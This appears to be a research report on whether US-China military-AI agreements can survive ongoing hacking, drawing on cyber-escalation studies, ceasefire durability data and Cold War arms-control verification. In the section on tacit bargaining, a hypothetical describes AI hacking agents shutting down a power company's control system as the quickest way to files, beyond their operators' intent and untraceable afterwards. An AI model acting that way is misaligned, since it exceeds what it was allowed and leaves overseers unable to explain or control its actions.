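Supporters and critics of the theory agree that hacking hasn't yet escalated into a conventional war, but they disagree about why. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, point out that cyber competition developed after the Cold War, when the major powers were avoiding all armed attacks on each other. Restraint in cyberspace may simply reflect that calm and could end with it.

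They frame the problem in terms of feedback. Negative feedback counteracts a disturbance, as a thermostat does, while positive feedback makes each move provoke a larger one. In quiet times, hacking seems to provide negative feedback, because it lets a leader act without killing anyone. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump cancelled airstrikes at the last minute and allowed a cyber operation against Iranian computer systems instead. Iran did not respond with violence.

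Healey and Jervis describe three ways this could reverse. Hacking over rising stakes could cause a crisis. A crisis over something else, such as a disputed island, could tempt states into more aggressive hacking. And if war seemed likely anyway, each side would have a reason to strike first, because cyber weapons work best by surprise and are often useless once the other side finds the flaw they depend on.

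Their evidence for positive feedback is that cyber forces have grown larger and bolder. The Pentagon's central cyber command had 25 people in 1998, over 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018, and operations that once seemed risky had become routine. Some of that growth must have happened because everything else was moving online too. They reply that officials repeatedly justified the build-up by pointing to their adversaries' audacity. This is only a partial answer, since officials who wanted a bigger budget would say that anyway.

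Healey and Snyder (2026) argue in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* that a stable balance needs something that removes the gain from pushing further, as the certainty of retaliation did for nuclear weapons, and they find nothing like it in cyberspace. They distinguish a balanced competition, in which each side wants gains within limits, from a competition for dominance. Limits are much harder to keep in a competition for dominance, because losing means living under the other side's rules. A Pentagon official has said that the United States "must dominate the cyber domain". If both governments come to think that AI will decide who dominates, they would have more to gain from an agreement about AI but would be less likely to reach one.

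Healey and Snyder doubt that tacit bargaining works well in practice, because each side regards its own moves as normal and the other's as treachery. Agencies of the same government can also send contradictory messages. The military might let ordinary espionage pass while the Justice Department indicts the spies. Something similar happened in August 2026, when the Justice Department seized QTFY's domains while the White House was preparing for Xi's visit.

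They also judge the doctrine by its results, and after eight years they see no obvious fall in the number or severity of attacks by states. This is a fair complaint about a policy that promised stability, but nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without it. They add that one of the steepest drops in hostile activity followed sustained American political pressure on China from 2013, rather than a military operation. If so, a promise of restraint in cyberspace can work for a while, which is more than one would expect from the theory. But Miller and Pollard wrote in 2019 that Chinese theft was continuing apace.

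Miller and Pollard raise a different objection, that hacking doesn't stay in cyberspace. China steals designs online as part of an economic strategy that also uses front companies and paid insiders, and the United States answers with sanctions and indictments. They also think it foolish to call the theft "agreed" when Washington regards it as a hostile act. An agreement can survive formally while a member violates it. Russia still belongs to the 1972 agreement with the United States on preventing incidents at sea, but its ships and aircraft still carry out unsafe manoeuvres that the agreement forbids.

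The two camps hold fairly similar views on agreements about hacking itself. Healey and Snyder find it hard to imagine how the usual models of arms control could apply to cyberspace. The camps disagree more about agreements on other subjects, including most commitments on military AI. If the structure of cyberspace keeps hacking separate from war, those agreements have some protection even in a crisis. But if hacking has stayed separate because the period has been calm, that protection will fail in the crisis the agreements were written for.

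### Incident data from quiet years

The best-known data come from the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which records publicly known operations between rival states. Valeriano and Jensen used it to study 272 operations from 2000 to 2016. Only 89, about a third, drew retaliation in cyberspace within a year. Of those responses, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website, and 25 of the other 35 were American responses to repeated Russian and Chinese operations. Retaliation was rarely more severe than the original attack.

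The data also support the claim that states mostly don't use hacking to coerce each other, or at least rarely succeed when they try. Only 11 operations produced even a temporary political concession, and in each case the attacker also used other means, such as sanctions or military threats.

These figures can't settle the argument about the causes of restraint, because they cover the quiet years that the critics have in mind. They also stop two years before persistent engagement began. A newer version of the dataset runs to 2020, according to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, and EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents V.1.2* (2024) lists 2,889 incidents up to May 2024. EuRepoC's larger total doesn't indicate escalation, because it includes many kinds of incident worldwide, while the other study counts only major operations between rivals. Both miss operations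 that nobody discovered or that victims kept quiet.

The figure of 89 also covers only retaliation by hacking. A government that answered an intrusion by cancelling a summit or walking out of AI talks would count as not having retaliated, even though such responses matter most for an agreement.

### Would a deadly hack bring airstrikes?

In an experiment described in Good Authority, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether people treat a cyberattack differently from a conventional attack that does the same damage. Almost 1,100 Americans, recruited through an online labour market, each read about an attack on critical American infrastructure. A presentation by Schneider (2018) lists nine versions, all attacks on a power plant, that varied the weapon (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and the harm.

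Among respondents asked about an attack that killed thousands, 42% supported retaliatory airstrikes if it was a cyberattack, compared with 55% if it was conventional and 62% if it was nuclear. Kreps and Schneider see this gap as a firebreak that makes people reluctant to answer hacking with force. Such a firebreak would help agreements on military AI, because leaders would face less public pressure to turn a hacking scandal into a military confrontation.

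But a gap of 13 percentage points is not very wide, and 42% is a lot of people in favour of bombing. *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) found in another experiment that Americans back retaliation in kind and become more willing to escalate as damage and deaths increase. The reason for the gap is also unclear. Kreps and Schneider suggest that hacking may be less frightening than bombs, whereas *Responding to Uncertainty* cites research showing that people react similarly to cyber and conventional terrorism.

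Healey and Jervis draw an alarming conclusion from the same survey, that an adversary has a reason to try a surprise cyberattack if Americans won't take it very seriously. Both interpretations could be right, since a public that is slow to anger makes a small hack safer for everyone but a large one more tempting. The survey measured what ordinary Americans say about an imaginary attack, not what a president would do, let alone a Chinese leader who faces different pressures.

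### War games with a hacked nuclear arsenal

Scholars interviewed in Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026) said they have little data on cyber operations and nuclear weapons together. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer generated some for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) by running the same war game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up a revolt and took over a border region. In the second, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

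The researchers randomly gave teams a cyber weapon that could probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons, a warning that the neighbour had such a weapon against them, both, or neither. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21% of the teams with only the cyber weapon used them, as did 11% of those with both the weapon and the warning. No team without the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, although teams with vulnerable arsenals had been expected to panic and launch first.

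Overconfidence seems to have been a bigger problem than fear. In the second scenario, 82% of teams that had the cyber weapon but no vulnerability used it, as did 92% of teams that had both. Over 30% of teams that hadn't received the weapon included it in their plans anyway. These results fit the theory's pessimism about promises of restraint in cyberspace, but they also support the critics, because the same players who had been fairly cautious in the first scenario became much bolder once war was under way.

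The result most relevant to AI is that many of the vulnerable teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by handing launch authority to junior commanders or by automating it. One team planned to protect its command system by taking it to "an autonomous level". The Lima commitment of 2024 is supposed to prevent such automation. The game therefore suggests that hacking could undermine an AI agreement that neither government wants to leave, if one side finds intruders in its nuclear command system, stops trusting the chain of human orders, and hands some of the launch decision to a machine.

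Each group had only about 29 teams, so 21% is roughly six teams. Nobody played the neighbour, so players never faced its response, and the researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon more powerful than any real one is likely to be. They also point out that if a government chose not to hack its rival's nuclear command, it would have no real way to verify that the rival was showing the same restraint.

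### AI agents and tacit bargaining

None of these studies tested fast-acting AI agents. Valeriano and Jensen's data end in 2016, the survey respondents judged a single attack described on paper, and people made every decision in the war game, which lasted about three hours.

Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, suggest measuring lag, the time between a move and a noticeable response, and gain, the size of the response relative to the move. Long lags and large gains make a conflict harder to control. Some intrusions now take hours while attribution still takes weeks, so several rounds of attack could take place before either government understands the first. AI could also reduce the gain by finding and fixing flaws before anyone exploits them. Healey and Singh don't claim to know which effect will be larger.

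AI agents seem to threaten tacit bargaining more than any other part of the theory, because it works only if each side can treat the other's conduct as deliberate. Suppose a Chinese ministry orders agents to copy files from an American power company, and one of them shuts down a control system because that is the quickest way to reach the files. American officials would see an attack on the grid and draw a conclusion about Beijing's limits that nobody in Beijing intended. Human hackers make such mistakes too, but they can usually tell their superiors what they did. A ministry running hundreds of agents might not know which of them had caused the shutdown or why, so it couldn't give Washington an accurate explanation even if it wanted to.

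## What do ceasefire data show about agreements made while hostility continues?

States have made too few agreements on AI for anyone to calculate how long such agreements last. Ceasefires are similar and much more numerous. In a ceasefire, enemies promise to stop one kind of act, usually shooting at each other, while their dispute, spying, propaganda and preparations for more fighting continue. An agreement on military AI between rivals who hack each other likewise rules out one kind of act and does not cover the others.

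Bara, Clayton and Rustad, in *Understanding Ceasefires* (2021), point out that violence rarely stops when a ceasefire begins and doesn't necessarily end the ceasefire. Whether it survives depends largely on how the parties handle breaches. They describe Wiehler's research on the Philippines, which found that a party that wants to keep a ceasefire must punish a breach hard enough to deter another, but not so hard that the ceasefire collapses. Mistaken or excessive retaliation can cause escalation, so both sides need reliable information about what happened. After an intrusion by AI agents, that information might take weeks to arrive.

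The Korean armistice of 1953 is probably the best-known ceasefire to have lasted despite a great deal of hostility. In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna (2003) asked why peace has held between North and South Korea despite constant tension, while it has often failed between India and Pakistan. In March 2013 North Korea declared the armistice void, and later that month hackers disabled computers at South Korean banks and broadcasters, an attack Seoul blamed on the North. Full-scale war did not resume. But a single case can't establish how often agreements survive such hostility.

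### The hazard rate

Researchers who compare many agreements usually use the hazard rate, the chance that an agreement ends in a given period if it has lasted until then. Medical researchers use the same measure to study patient survival.

To illustrate with hypothetical rates, suppose that agreements end at a constant, continuous rate of 10% a year. The share still in place after t years is e^(−0.1t), so half have ended after ln 2 ÷ 0.1 years, or about 7. At 20% a year, half have ended after about 3.5 years. After ten years, 37% of agreements would remain at the 10% rate and 14% at the 20% rate.

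Peace agreements seem to fail at roughly comparable rates. *Peace Agreement Provisions and the Durability of Peace* (Kane, 2019) cites a study of 216 agreements signed between 1975 and 2011, mostly in civil wars. Of these agreements, 58% ended the violence for at least five years, which implies a failure rate of about 11% a year if the rate is constant. *Why Peace endures* (Caplan, 2017) cites an estimate that 40% of countries emerging from civil war return to violence within a decade, or about 5% a year on the same assumption. Kane's figure is probably higher partly because it counts agreements that never stopped the fighting.

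An agreement's risk of collapse is rarely constant over time. Many ceasefires fail within weeks, and those that survive the first few months are sturdier as a group. An average taken from new agreements is therefore a poor guide to one that has already lasted some time.

### Do ceasefires reduce fighting?

*Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest collection of cases, compiled by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. It covers 2,202 ceasefires in 109 civil conflicts across 66 countries between 1989 and 2020. Some are detailed written agreements, others are verbal, and in some only one side promised to stop fighting. About 70% have no provisions for monitoring or verification, according to Bara, Clayton and Rustad, so most resemble the declared restraint of Lima and Shenzhen more than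 a verified limit.

*Bayesian hidden Markov models for latent variable labeling assignments in conflict research* (Williams, Hermansen and colleagues, 2021) used these data to examine whether ceasefires reduce fighting. Its model uses weekly battle deaths in each country to estimate whether the country was in a state of no violence, stable violence or intensified violence. The analysis left out ceasefires meant to end a war for good. A ceasefire made a move from stable violence to no violence about 3.5 times as likely in any given week, which for an average country implies a rise from just under 1% to about 3%. So ceasefires seem to help, but fighting usually continues the following week even with a ceasefire in effect.

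Williams and colleagues also found that violence tended to intensify in the two weeks before a ceasefire. They suggest that each side fights harder to strengthen its position before the fighting stops, although heavier fighting could also make leaders more willing to accept a ceasefire. Similarly, if Washington and Beijing announced that a cap on AI training would take effect in six months, each would have a reason to finish its largest training runs before then and to steal whatever it could from the other.

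### Three types of ceasefire

Clayton and Sticher's *The Logic of Ceasefires in Civil War* sorts written ceasefires in civil wars from 1990 to 2019 by their terms.

- A cessation of hostilities is a promise to stop fighting, with no mechanism for checking compliance.
- A preliminary ceasefire adds such a mechanism, for example monitors who investigate alleged violations.
- A definitive ceasefire also provides for fighters to demobilise, and comes with terms on the dispute that caused the war.

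In this analysis, a ceasefire ended when battle deaths passed a threshold or the parties replaced it with a new ceasefire. *Ceasefires as bargaining instruments in intrastate conflicts* (Sticher 2021) gives the detailed estimates, which cover 190 ceasefires. Compared with a cessation of hostilities, the hazard of ending was 52% lower for a preliminary ceasefire and 71% lower for a definitive one. If cessations of hostilities ended at 20% a year, as in the earlier example, preliminary ceasefires would end at a little under 10% a year, and half would have ended after about 7 years instead of 3.5.

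About half of the 147 ceasefires that ended did so only because the parties replaced them, so these figures need some care. When Sticher counted only a return to violence as an ending, the hazard was 50% lower for preliminary ceasefires and 57% lower for definitive ones. The difference between the two types could easily be due to chance. Most of the measurable benefit seems to come from adding a way to check compliance.

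The same problem would arise in judging an AI agreement. If the two governments replaced the Lima commitment with a treaty that also covered early-warning systems, the commitment would no longer be in force, but it would not have failed.

### What counts as breaking an agreement

How long a ceasefire lasts also depends on how much violence counts as ending it. When Sticher used a threshold of a single battle death, almost 70% of cessations of hostilities, about 50% of preliminary ceasefires and 30% of definitive ones had ended within three months. With a threshold of 25 or 100 deaths, the same ceasefires counted as lasting longer.

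This matters for agreements between states that hack each other every day. If the United States and China treated every intrusion into a military network as a breach of an AI agreement, the agreement would end within days. With the same hacking, it might last for decades if they counted only an attack that killed people or disabled a nuclear command system.

Governments don't choose their thresholds freely, though, as Colombia's peace talks with the FARC guerrillas show. The early, secret talks continued through major offensives by both sides. After the talks became public in 2012, opponents of President Juan Manuel Santos used the continuing violence against him. In late 2014 FARC members kidnapped a general, and Santos suspended the talks. According to Sticher, Santos was responding to the public outcry and hadn't lost trust in the FARC's commitment. The guerrillas soon released the general,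 the talks resumed, and the two sides reached a peace agreement in 2016.

An American president might likewise tolerate a Chinese intrusion in private, then cancel a round of AI talks once the press reported it. The previous section's theory, that each government already assumes the other is hacking it, doesn't account for voters who don't assume this. The Colombian case also suggests that suspending talks need not end them.

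### Do strong terms make peace last?

Clayton and Sticher's data come from civil wars, while Fortna studied wars between states, which are a closer match for Washington and Beijing. According to Kane, Fortna's study covers 48 ceasefires in wars that ended between 1946 and 1997. Using hazard analysis, Fortna found that stronger agreements lasted longer, after controlling for factors such as how decisively one side had won, how destructive the war had been and how evenly matched the two sides were.

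The abstract of *Scraps of Paper?* names four measures that affected how long peace lasted:

- demilitarised zones, which both armies must keep out of;
- explicit guarantees by an outside state;
- peacekeepers;
- joint commissions, in which the two sides settle disputes about the agreement.

Arms control, the measure most like a limit on military AI, isn't on this list. Kane does include "arms and troop control measures" among the provisions that Fortna associates with longer peace, but that broad category also contains buffer zones and troop withdrawals, which could account for the entire positive result. Fortna's work therefore gives much better support for buffer zones and commissions than for limits on weapons. Williams and colleagues say that the analysis has serious methodological limitations.

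Enemies may agree to strong terms only when they already want peace, so the terms may get credit for peace that would have happened anyway. Sticher's own theory implies that this is partly true in civil wars. Leaders who want a settlement accept monitors because an accidental clash could wreck the talks, while those who still hope to win don't want monitors because they make a ceasefire harder to exploit. The parties to a monitored ceasefire were therefore already more likely to keep it.

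A simple comparison can also understate how much an agreement's terms help, if parties adopt stronger terms when they expect trouble. Sticher found that definitive ceasefires with monitoring ended sooner than those without it, possibly for this reason. Fortna similarly argues in *Peace Time* that states that have fought each other usually invest more in keeping the peace when it is hardest to achieve.

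Both arguments seem plausible to some extent, and which one applies to AI probably depends on who chooses the terms. Outsiders can press for peacekeepers where they fear another war. But no outsider can make the United States or China accept inspectors, so if the two countries ever agreed to verified limits on AI, their agreement would be strong evidence that both wanted restraint. The inspectors might still help, since Sticher's counterfactual study of one episode in the Colombian talks suggests that monitoring had some effect beyond what the parties' intentions explain.

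### Agreements reached under pressure

Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, accept that monitoring and penalties can help, but emphasise whether the terms match what each side thinks it could get by fighting on. When an outside power pushes enemies to stop before the war has shown who would win, at least one of them may soon want better terms. Werner and Yuen found that ceasefires reached under such pressure were more likely to fail, and that ceasefires lasted longer when the fighting had consistently favoured one side.

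The type of outside pressure also matters. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina 2020) matched similar ceasefires with and without such pressure, using cases that began between 1914 and 2001. Diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown and military pressure with longer peace, while economic pressure made no difference in the long run. Presumably, an outside power willing to use force can deter both sides from resuming the fighting, while one that relies on diplomacy alone can get them to sign an agreement but can do little to make them keep it.

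Nobody can apply military pressure to Washington or Beijing, so their agreements would be voluntary, which mostly improves the chances that they last. But leaders who want something to announce at a summit are also under a kind of pressure, and the Shenzhen understanding may be a result of it. Werner and Yuen's argument about expectations is more worrying, because the terms of an AI agreement would reflect each side's view of who was ahead when they signed, and in AI that view can change within months. A government that thought it had caught up would have a reason to reopen an agreement made when it was behind, even if nobody had cheated.

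### Hostility that changes form

A ceasefire mostly restrains fighting between the parties that sign it, and other violence may continue. *Does Violence End* (Yamada, 2026), a student working paper from the University of Toronto, compared violence in the 12 months before and after 191 civil war ceasefires. Battles between governments and rebels fell by 28%. Violence between non-state groups fell by 9% and attacks on civilians by 7%, but both changes could be due to chance. As a result, violence between non-state groups became 26% more common relative to battles, and this shift is unlikely to be due to chance.

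The estimated size of the fall in battles isn't reliable. A different statistical model of Yamada's put it at only 12%, which could be chance. The evidence that the mix of violence changed is stronger, because several of Yamada's tests agreed. The type of ceasefire also mattered a great deal. After definitive ceasefires, battles fell by about 73% and attacks on civilians by 49%. After plain cessations of hostilities, battles hardly changed, and violence between non-state groups rose by 27%.

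Yamada suggests several reasons a ceasefire might restrain some kinds of violence more than others. It binds only the groups that signed it, and their leaders may not control every faction. Battles between signatories are also easy to see and attribute, while an attack by an allied militia is easier to deny.

Rivalry between great powers resembles this in some ways. Nuclear weapons make open war between the United States and China extremely dangerous, and much of their hostility takes place in networks, where it is cheaper and easier to deny. China's use of contractors such as the Nanjing company behind QTFY is a bit like using militias. Leaders sometimes deliberately substitute hacking for force, as Trump did with Iran in 2019.

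But the resemblance doesn't mean that agreements push hostility into cyberspace. Yamada describes the finding as a changed mix, not displacement, because violence between non-state groups fell slightly overall. The rise after plain cessations of hostilities looks more like displacement, but it is one of many results Yamada tested, and the data can't establish why it happened. QTFY's hacking dates back to 2018, and the first US-China commitment on AI came in 2024, so the hacking didn't begin as a way around that commitment.

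Displacement could still happen under a stricter agreement. If both countries agreed to require human approval for every drone strike, some of the engineers and money now devoted to autonomous drones might go into autonomous hacking tools, which the agreement wouldn't cover. Hacking would then get worse even though the agreement had worked as intended.

More hacking could then put the agreement at risk, particularly if outsiders joined in. *Muddying the Waters* (2023), a study of African civil wars between 1990 and 2015, found that ceasefires broke down faster when more organisations were active against the government and when those organisations were more ideologically divided. The study attributes this to changes in the balance of power between government and rebels. Private hackers would hardly affect the balance between rival states, but those working for money or a cause, using tools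 such as Artex, could cause incidents that each government blames on the other.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of this evidence comes from civil wars, which are unusually hard to settle. Kane reports a finding by Barbara Walter that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 20% of civil wars. Walter's explanation is that rebels who hand over their weapons have no protection if the government breaks its word, so they need an outside power to guarantee the deal. The United States and China wouldn't have to disarm to keep a promise about human control, and they can maintain a hotline without becoming vulnerable. In these respects, the civil war data probably understate the chances that a US-China agreement would last.

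A cap on training would be different because a country that stopped training larger models while its rival secretly continued might fall behind and struggle to catch up, a position close to that of Walter's disarmed rebels. Several later studies that Kane reviews also found that outside guarantees help peace last, but no country or organisation could plausibly give one to the two strongest states in the world.

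What the rivalry is about also matters. Bara, Clayton and Rustad describe a study by Hanson of long truces, which stop the fighting without settling the dispute. More than a third of separatist conflicts since 1989 had one, but they were rare where rebels wanted to take over the central government. Hanson argues that separatist fighting is usually confined to one area and has limited stakes, so both sides can live with an unresolved dispute. If Washington and Beijing see AI as a contest for world dominance, their rivalry is more like a fight over the central government than a separatist conflict.

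A more basic problem is that the datasets measure violence by deaths. The event data that Yamada, Sticher, and Williams and colleagues use include an incident only if it killed at least one person, and hacking almost never does. If a government and a rebel group hacked each other daily for ten years without killing anyone, these studies would record no violations. The studies show that agreements often survive some killing, which is a more serious provocation than most hacking, but they don't show whether hacking makes an agreement more likely to fail.

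Finally, ceasefires restrain fighting, while a limit on AI mostly restrains preparation. A country that is shelled knows within minutes that somebody has broken the ceasefire and can respond at once. A country that carried out an illegal training run might benefit for years before anyone else noticed. A ceasefire can often rely on the threat of immediate retaliation, but an AI agreement couldn't do so without some way of detecting violations.

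### Which findings carry over

The confidence levels in this table are judgements about how well each finding applies to AI agreements between the United States and China.

| Finding about ceasefires | Does it apply to AI agreements? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements can outlast hostile acts that they were never meant to stop | Yes, since many ceasefires have survived worse than espionage | Fairly high |
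| Agreements with a way to check compliance last longer than bare promises | Probably, though willing parties explain part of the difference | Moderate |
| Joint commissions help peace last | Probably, because they need no outside enforcer | Moderate |
| Outside guarantees and peacekeepers help peace last | No, because nobody could play that role | High |
| Limits on weapons help peace last | Unclear even for ceasefires | Low |
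| Terms that no longer match the balance of power invite renegotiation | Probably, and perhaps more so because AI changes quickly | Moderate |
| Restraint in one area leaves hostility elsewhere | Yes | High |
| Restraint in one area pushes hostility elsewhere | Possibly, under a stricter agreement than any so far | Low |

Ceasefire hazard rates shouldn't be used for AI agreements. A figure such as 11% a year reflects the risks of particular civil wars and a particular definition of failure, and neither applies to a promise about AI. The comparisons between types of agreement are more useful, because agreements with some way of checking compliance could still last longer than those without one, even if AI agreements in general were more or less durable than ceasefires.

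## How did nuclear arms control live alongside spying?

The United States and the Soviet Union spied on each other throughout the Cold War, and from 1972 they also limited their long-range nuclear weapons. Their record is therefore better evidence than ceasefires of whether spying ruins agreements. Moscow had spent years rejecting inspections as a cover for espionage, so the two governments used some of their spying to check compliance instead. This arrangement outlasted many spy scandals and the Soviet Union itself.

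### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. Explosions in the atmosphere are hard to hide, but underground ones shake the ground much as small earthquakes do. American scientists thought they could be sure about some tremors only by sending people to look. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977), a paper by a RAND Corporation analyst, recounts that Washington insisted on some form of on-site inspection from 1946 to 1970. Moscow usually replied that inspection before complete disarmament was an excuse for espionage.

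The two sides haggled for years over the number of inspections. In August 1960 Moscow offered three, against an American suggestion of 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, claiming that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted what he took to be an American offer of two to four a year. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* says that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted he had mentioned eight to ten, in informal conversations without an interpreter.

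By April 1963 the gap had narrowed, with the Soviet Union offering three inspections a year and the United States and Britain asking for seven. John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that this difference "should not be impossible to resolve", in a letter printed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963). But the two sides also hadn't agreed on how inspectors would work. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number first, while Kennedy and Macmillan wanted to settle most of the other questions before that.

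On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew even the three inspections he had offered. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, assured him that inspectors wouldn't spy. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev compared this to a cat promising to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, Khrushchev answered that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

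Khrushchev had reason to worry about the Americans finding his missiles. The Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, and an enemy that knew where they were could try to destroy them in a first strike. In July 1962 the US ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, described Khrushchev as obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, though Thompson suspected that something else mattered more. At the 1963 meeting Khrushchev offered to admit Western inspectors to railway junctions, airfields and ports to guard against surprise attack, if Soviet inspectors got the same access in the West. When Harriman asked whether this would include missile bases, Khrushchev said no.

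The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from a distance. Both superpowers carried on testing underground. The fear of spying made the agreement much narrower but didn't prevent it.

### Satellites in place of inspectors

In the same month as the talk about the cat, Khrushchev suggested to Belgium's foreign minister that satellites could replace inspectors, according to Perry. Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, and Moscow had at first condemned spy satellites as equally illegal. *Technology and politics*, a chapter on verification from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that the Soviet Union dropped its objection in 1963 without explanation. It had probably realised that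 satellites would be as useful to it as to the Americans. It also helped that, until 1978, American officials refused to admit in public that they photographed Soviet territory from space.

By then American satellites were taking good photographs. CORONA covered large areas, and from 1963 GAMBIT took detailed pictures of particular sites. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* quotes a 1968 intelligence report stating flatly that the Soviet Union had established no new complexes for intercontinental missiles in the past year. The officials who ran the satellites worried that negotiators expected too much of them, but the talks also helped their programs. The Nixon administration cancelled a new satellite, HEXAGON, in 1969 to save money, then reversed itself partly because its negotiating proposals depended on satellite pictures.

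Negotiators also chose limits that satellites could check. From about 1966, American planners shifted their focus from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes, because satellites could count launchers more easily. Sidney Graybeal, a former American arms control official, explained this in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

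The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972, together known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles. A five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers, including about 1,618 Soviet and 1,054 American launchers for intercontinental missiles. Article XII of the ABM Treaty contained the bargain on checking:

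- Each side would check the other's compliance with its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites and other sensors that don't enter the other's territory.
- Neither would interfere with the other's national technical means.
- Neither would use deliberate concealment that impeded them.

The ABM Treaty legally protected one kind of spying, provided that it respected international law. Satellites qualified because they travel through space, which no state owns, while spy planes and secret agents enter a country without permission. Spying by human agents remained a serious crime, but both governments continued it. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold naval codes to the Soviets from the late 1960s until 1985. Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer, passed weapons secrets to the CIA from 1979 until his arrest in 1985, and the Soviets executed him. Neither case led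 either government to leave the treaty.

The treaty didn't define national technical means. American officials feared that a list would reveal secret systems or leave unlisted ones unprotected, and Moscow apparently didn't want to legitimise American listening posts in third countries. The vagueness made the treaty easier to sign, but let each side decide later that some kinds of spying didn't qualify.

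### The dispute over missile signals

During a test flight, a missile radios data about its performance, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground. Telemetry helped eavesdroppers work out how much weight a missile could carry, which the SALT II treaty of 1979 limited, and estimate its accuracy, which the treaty didn't limit. So a state that let its rival listen for the sake of the treaty was also giving away military secrets.

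According to SIPRI, the Soviet Union began encrypting its telemetry in the mid-1970s, when it learned through espionage how good American satellite monitoring was. It may have learned this from Christopher Boyce, a clerk at an American satellite contractor, whom a US court convicted in 1977 of selling secrets to Moscow. In this case, human spying damaged the monitoring the agreements relied on.

SALT II allowed each side to encrypt telemetry except where this impeded verification, a rule that was almost impossible to apply. When American officials complained, the Soviets reportedly asked which data they needed and which were missing. The Americans were reluctant to answer fully because that would have shown Moscow what their antennas could and couldn't pick up. American agencies were also divided. The CIA had spent heavily on listening satellites and wanted a complete ban on encryption, while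 parts of the armed forces apparently wanted to keep the option for themselves. In January 1984 Ronald Reagan included encryption in a list of alleged Soviet violations sent to Congress.

The two governments resolved the dispute only after the Cold War had ended, in the START I treaty of 1991. The treaty banned most encryption of telemetry and required each side to give the other recordings from its tests.

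### A private place to complain

The ABM Treaty also set up the Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet officials met in Geneva to discuss compliance. Its remit included unintended interference with national technical means, so the two governments could raise complaints there about the spying itself. Its rules kept proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. By September 1979 the commission had held 15 sessions, and Graybeal and his successor as US commissioner, Robert Buchheim, told senators how its main disputes had ended.

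| Complaint | Raised by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New silos that might have held extra missiles | United States | The Soviets said they were launch-control posts, and Washington accepted this in 1977 after collecting more intelligence |
| An air-defence radar that seemed to track missiles in tests | United States | The Soviets denied a breach, and the activity stopped soon afterwards |
| 41 old launchers not dismantled on time | Soviet Union admitted it first | The Soviets finished the work and held back new submarines from sea trials until then |
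| Shelters that hid American missile silos from view | Soviet Union | The United States nearly halved their size, then stopped using them in 1979 |
| The SS-19, a new Soviet missile larger than Washington thought allowed | United States | It broke no agreed rule, and SALT II later defined the limit |

Buchheim and Graybeal were judging their own work, and critics were less impressed. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) pointed out that the SS-19 had a volume of about 100 cubic metres, compared with 69 for the missile it replaced. American intelligence easily detected the larger missile. Better spying would not have helped, because the problem was a loophole in the agreement's text. Washington had relied on its own definition of a "heavy" missile, which Moscow had refused to accept.

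Privacy helped because an accusation can expose the source behind it. Perry noted that the United States could stop a violation only by revealing that it knew, and it might then lose its means of detection. Graybeal thought the commission had largely solved this problem, and said that in the radar case the Americans had made their point without exposing how they knew. But the commission also needed governments that wanted to use it, and SIPRI reported that by 1985 the Reagan administration was reluctant to recognise a body associated with SALT.

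### Why earlier agreements ended

Spying seems to have contributed to some breakdowns, but it was not the main cause of any of the four in this table.

| Agreement | Main reason it ended | Part played by spying |
|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | The Soviet Union resumed testing, arguing that the United States was ahead | The U-2 affair wrecked a summit in May 1960, but the moratorium lasted another 16 months |
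| SALT II, signed in 1979 | The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan stopped ratification, and Reagan abandoned the limits in 1986, alleging cheating | Encrypted telemetry was one of the allegations |
| ABM Treaty, 1972–2002 | The United States wanted missile defences that the treaty banned | None apparent |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987–2019 | The United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied | Intelligence exposed the missile |

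The testing moratorium is the hardest case to judge. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, attributes the difficulties in the talks to doubts about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing and the contest for public opinion. The doubts about verification arose partly because Moscow feared inspectors would spy, so suspicion of espionage affected the talks indirectly.

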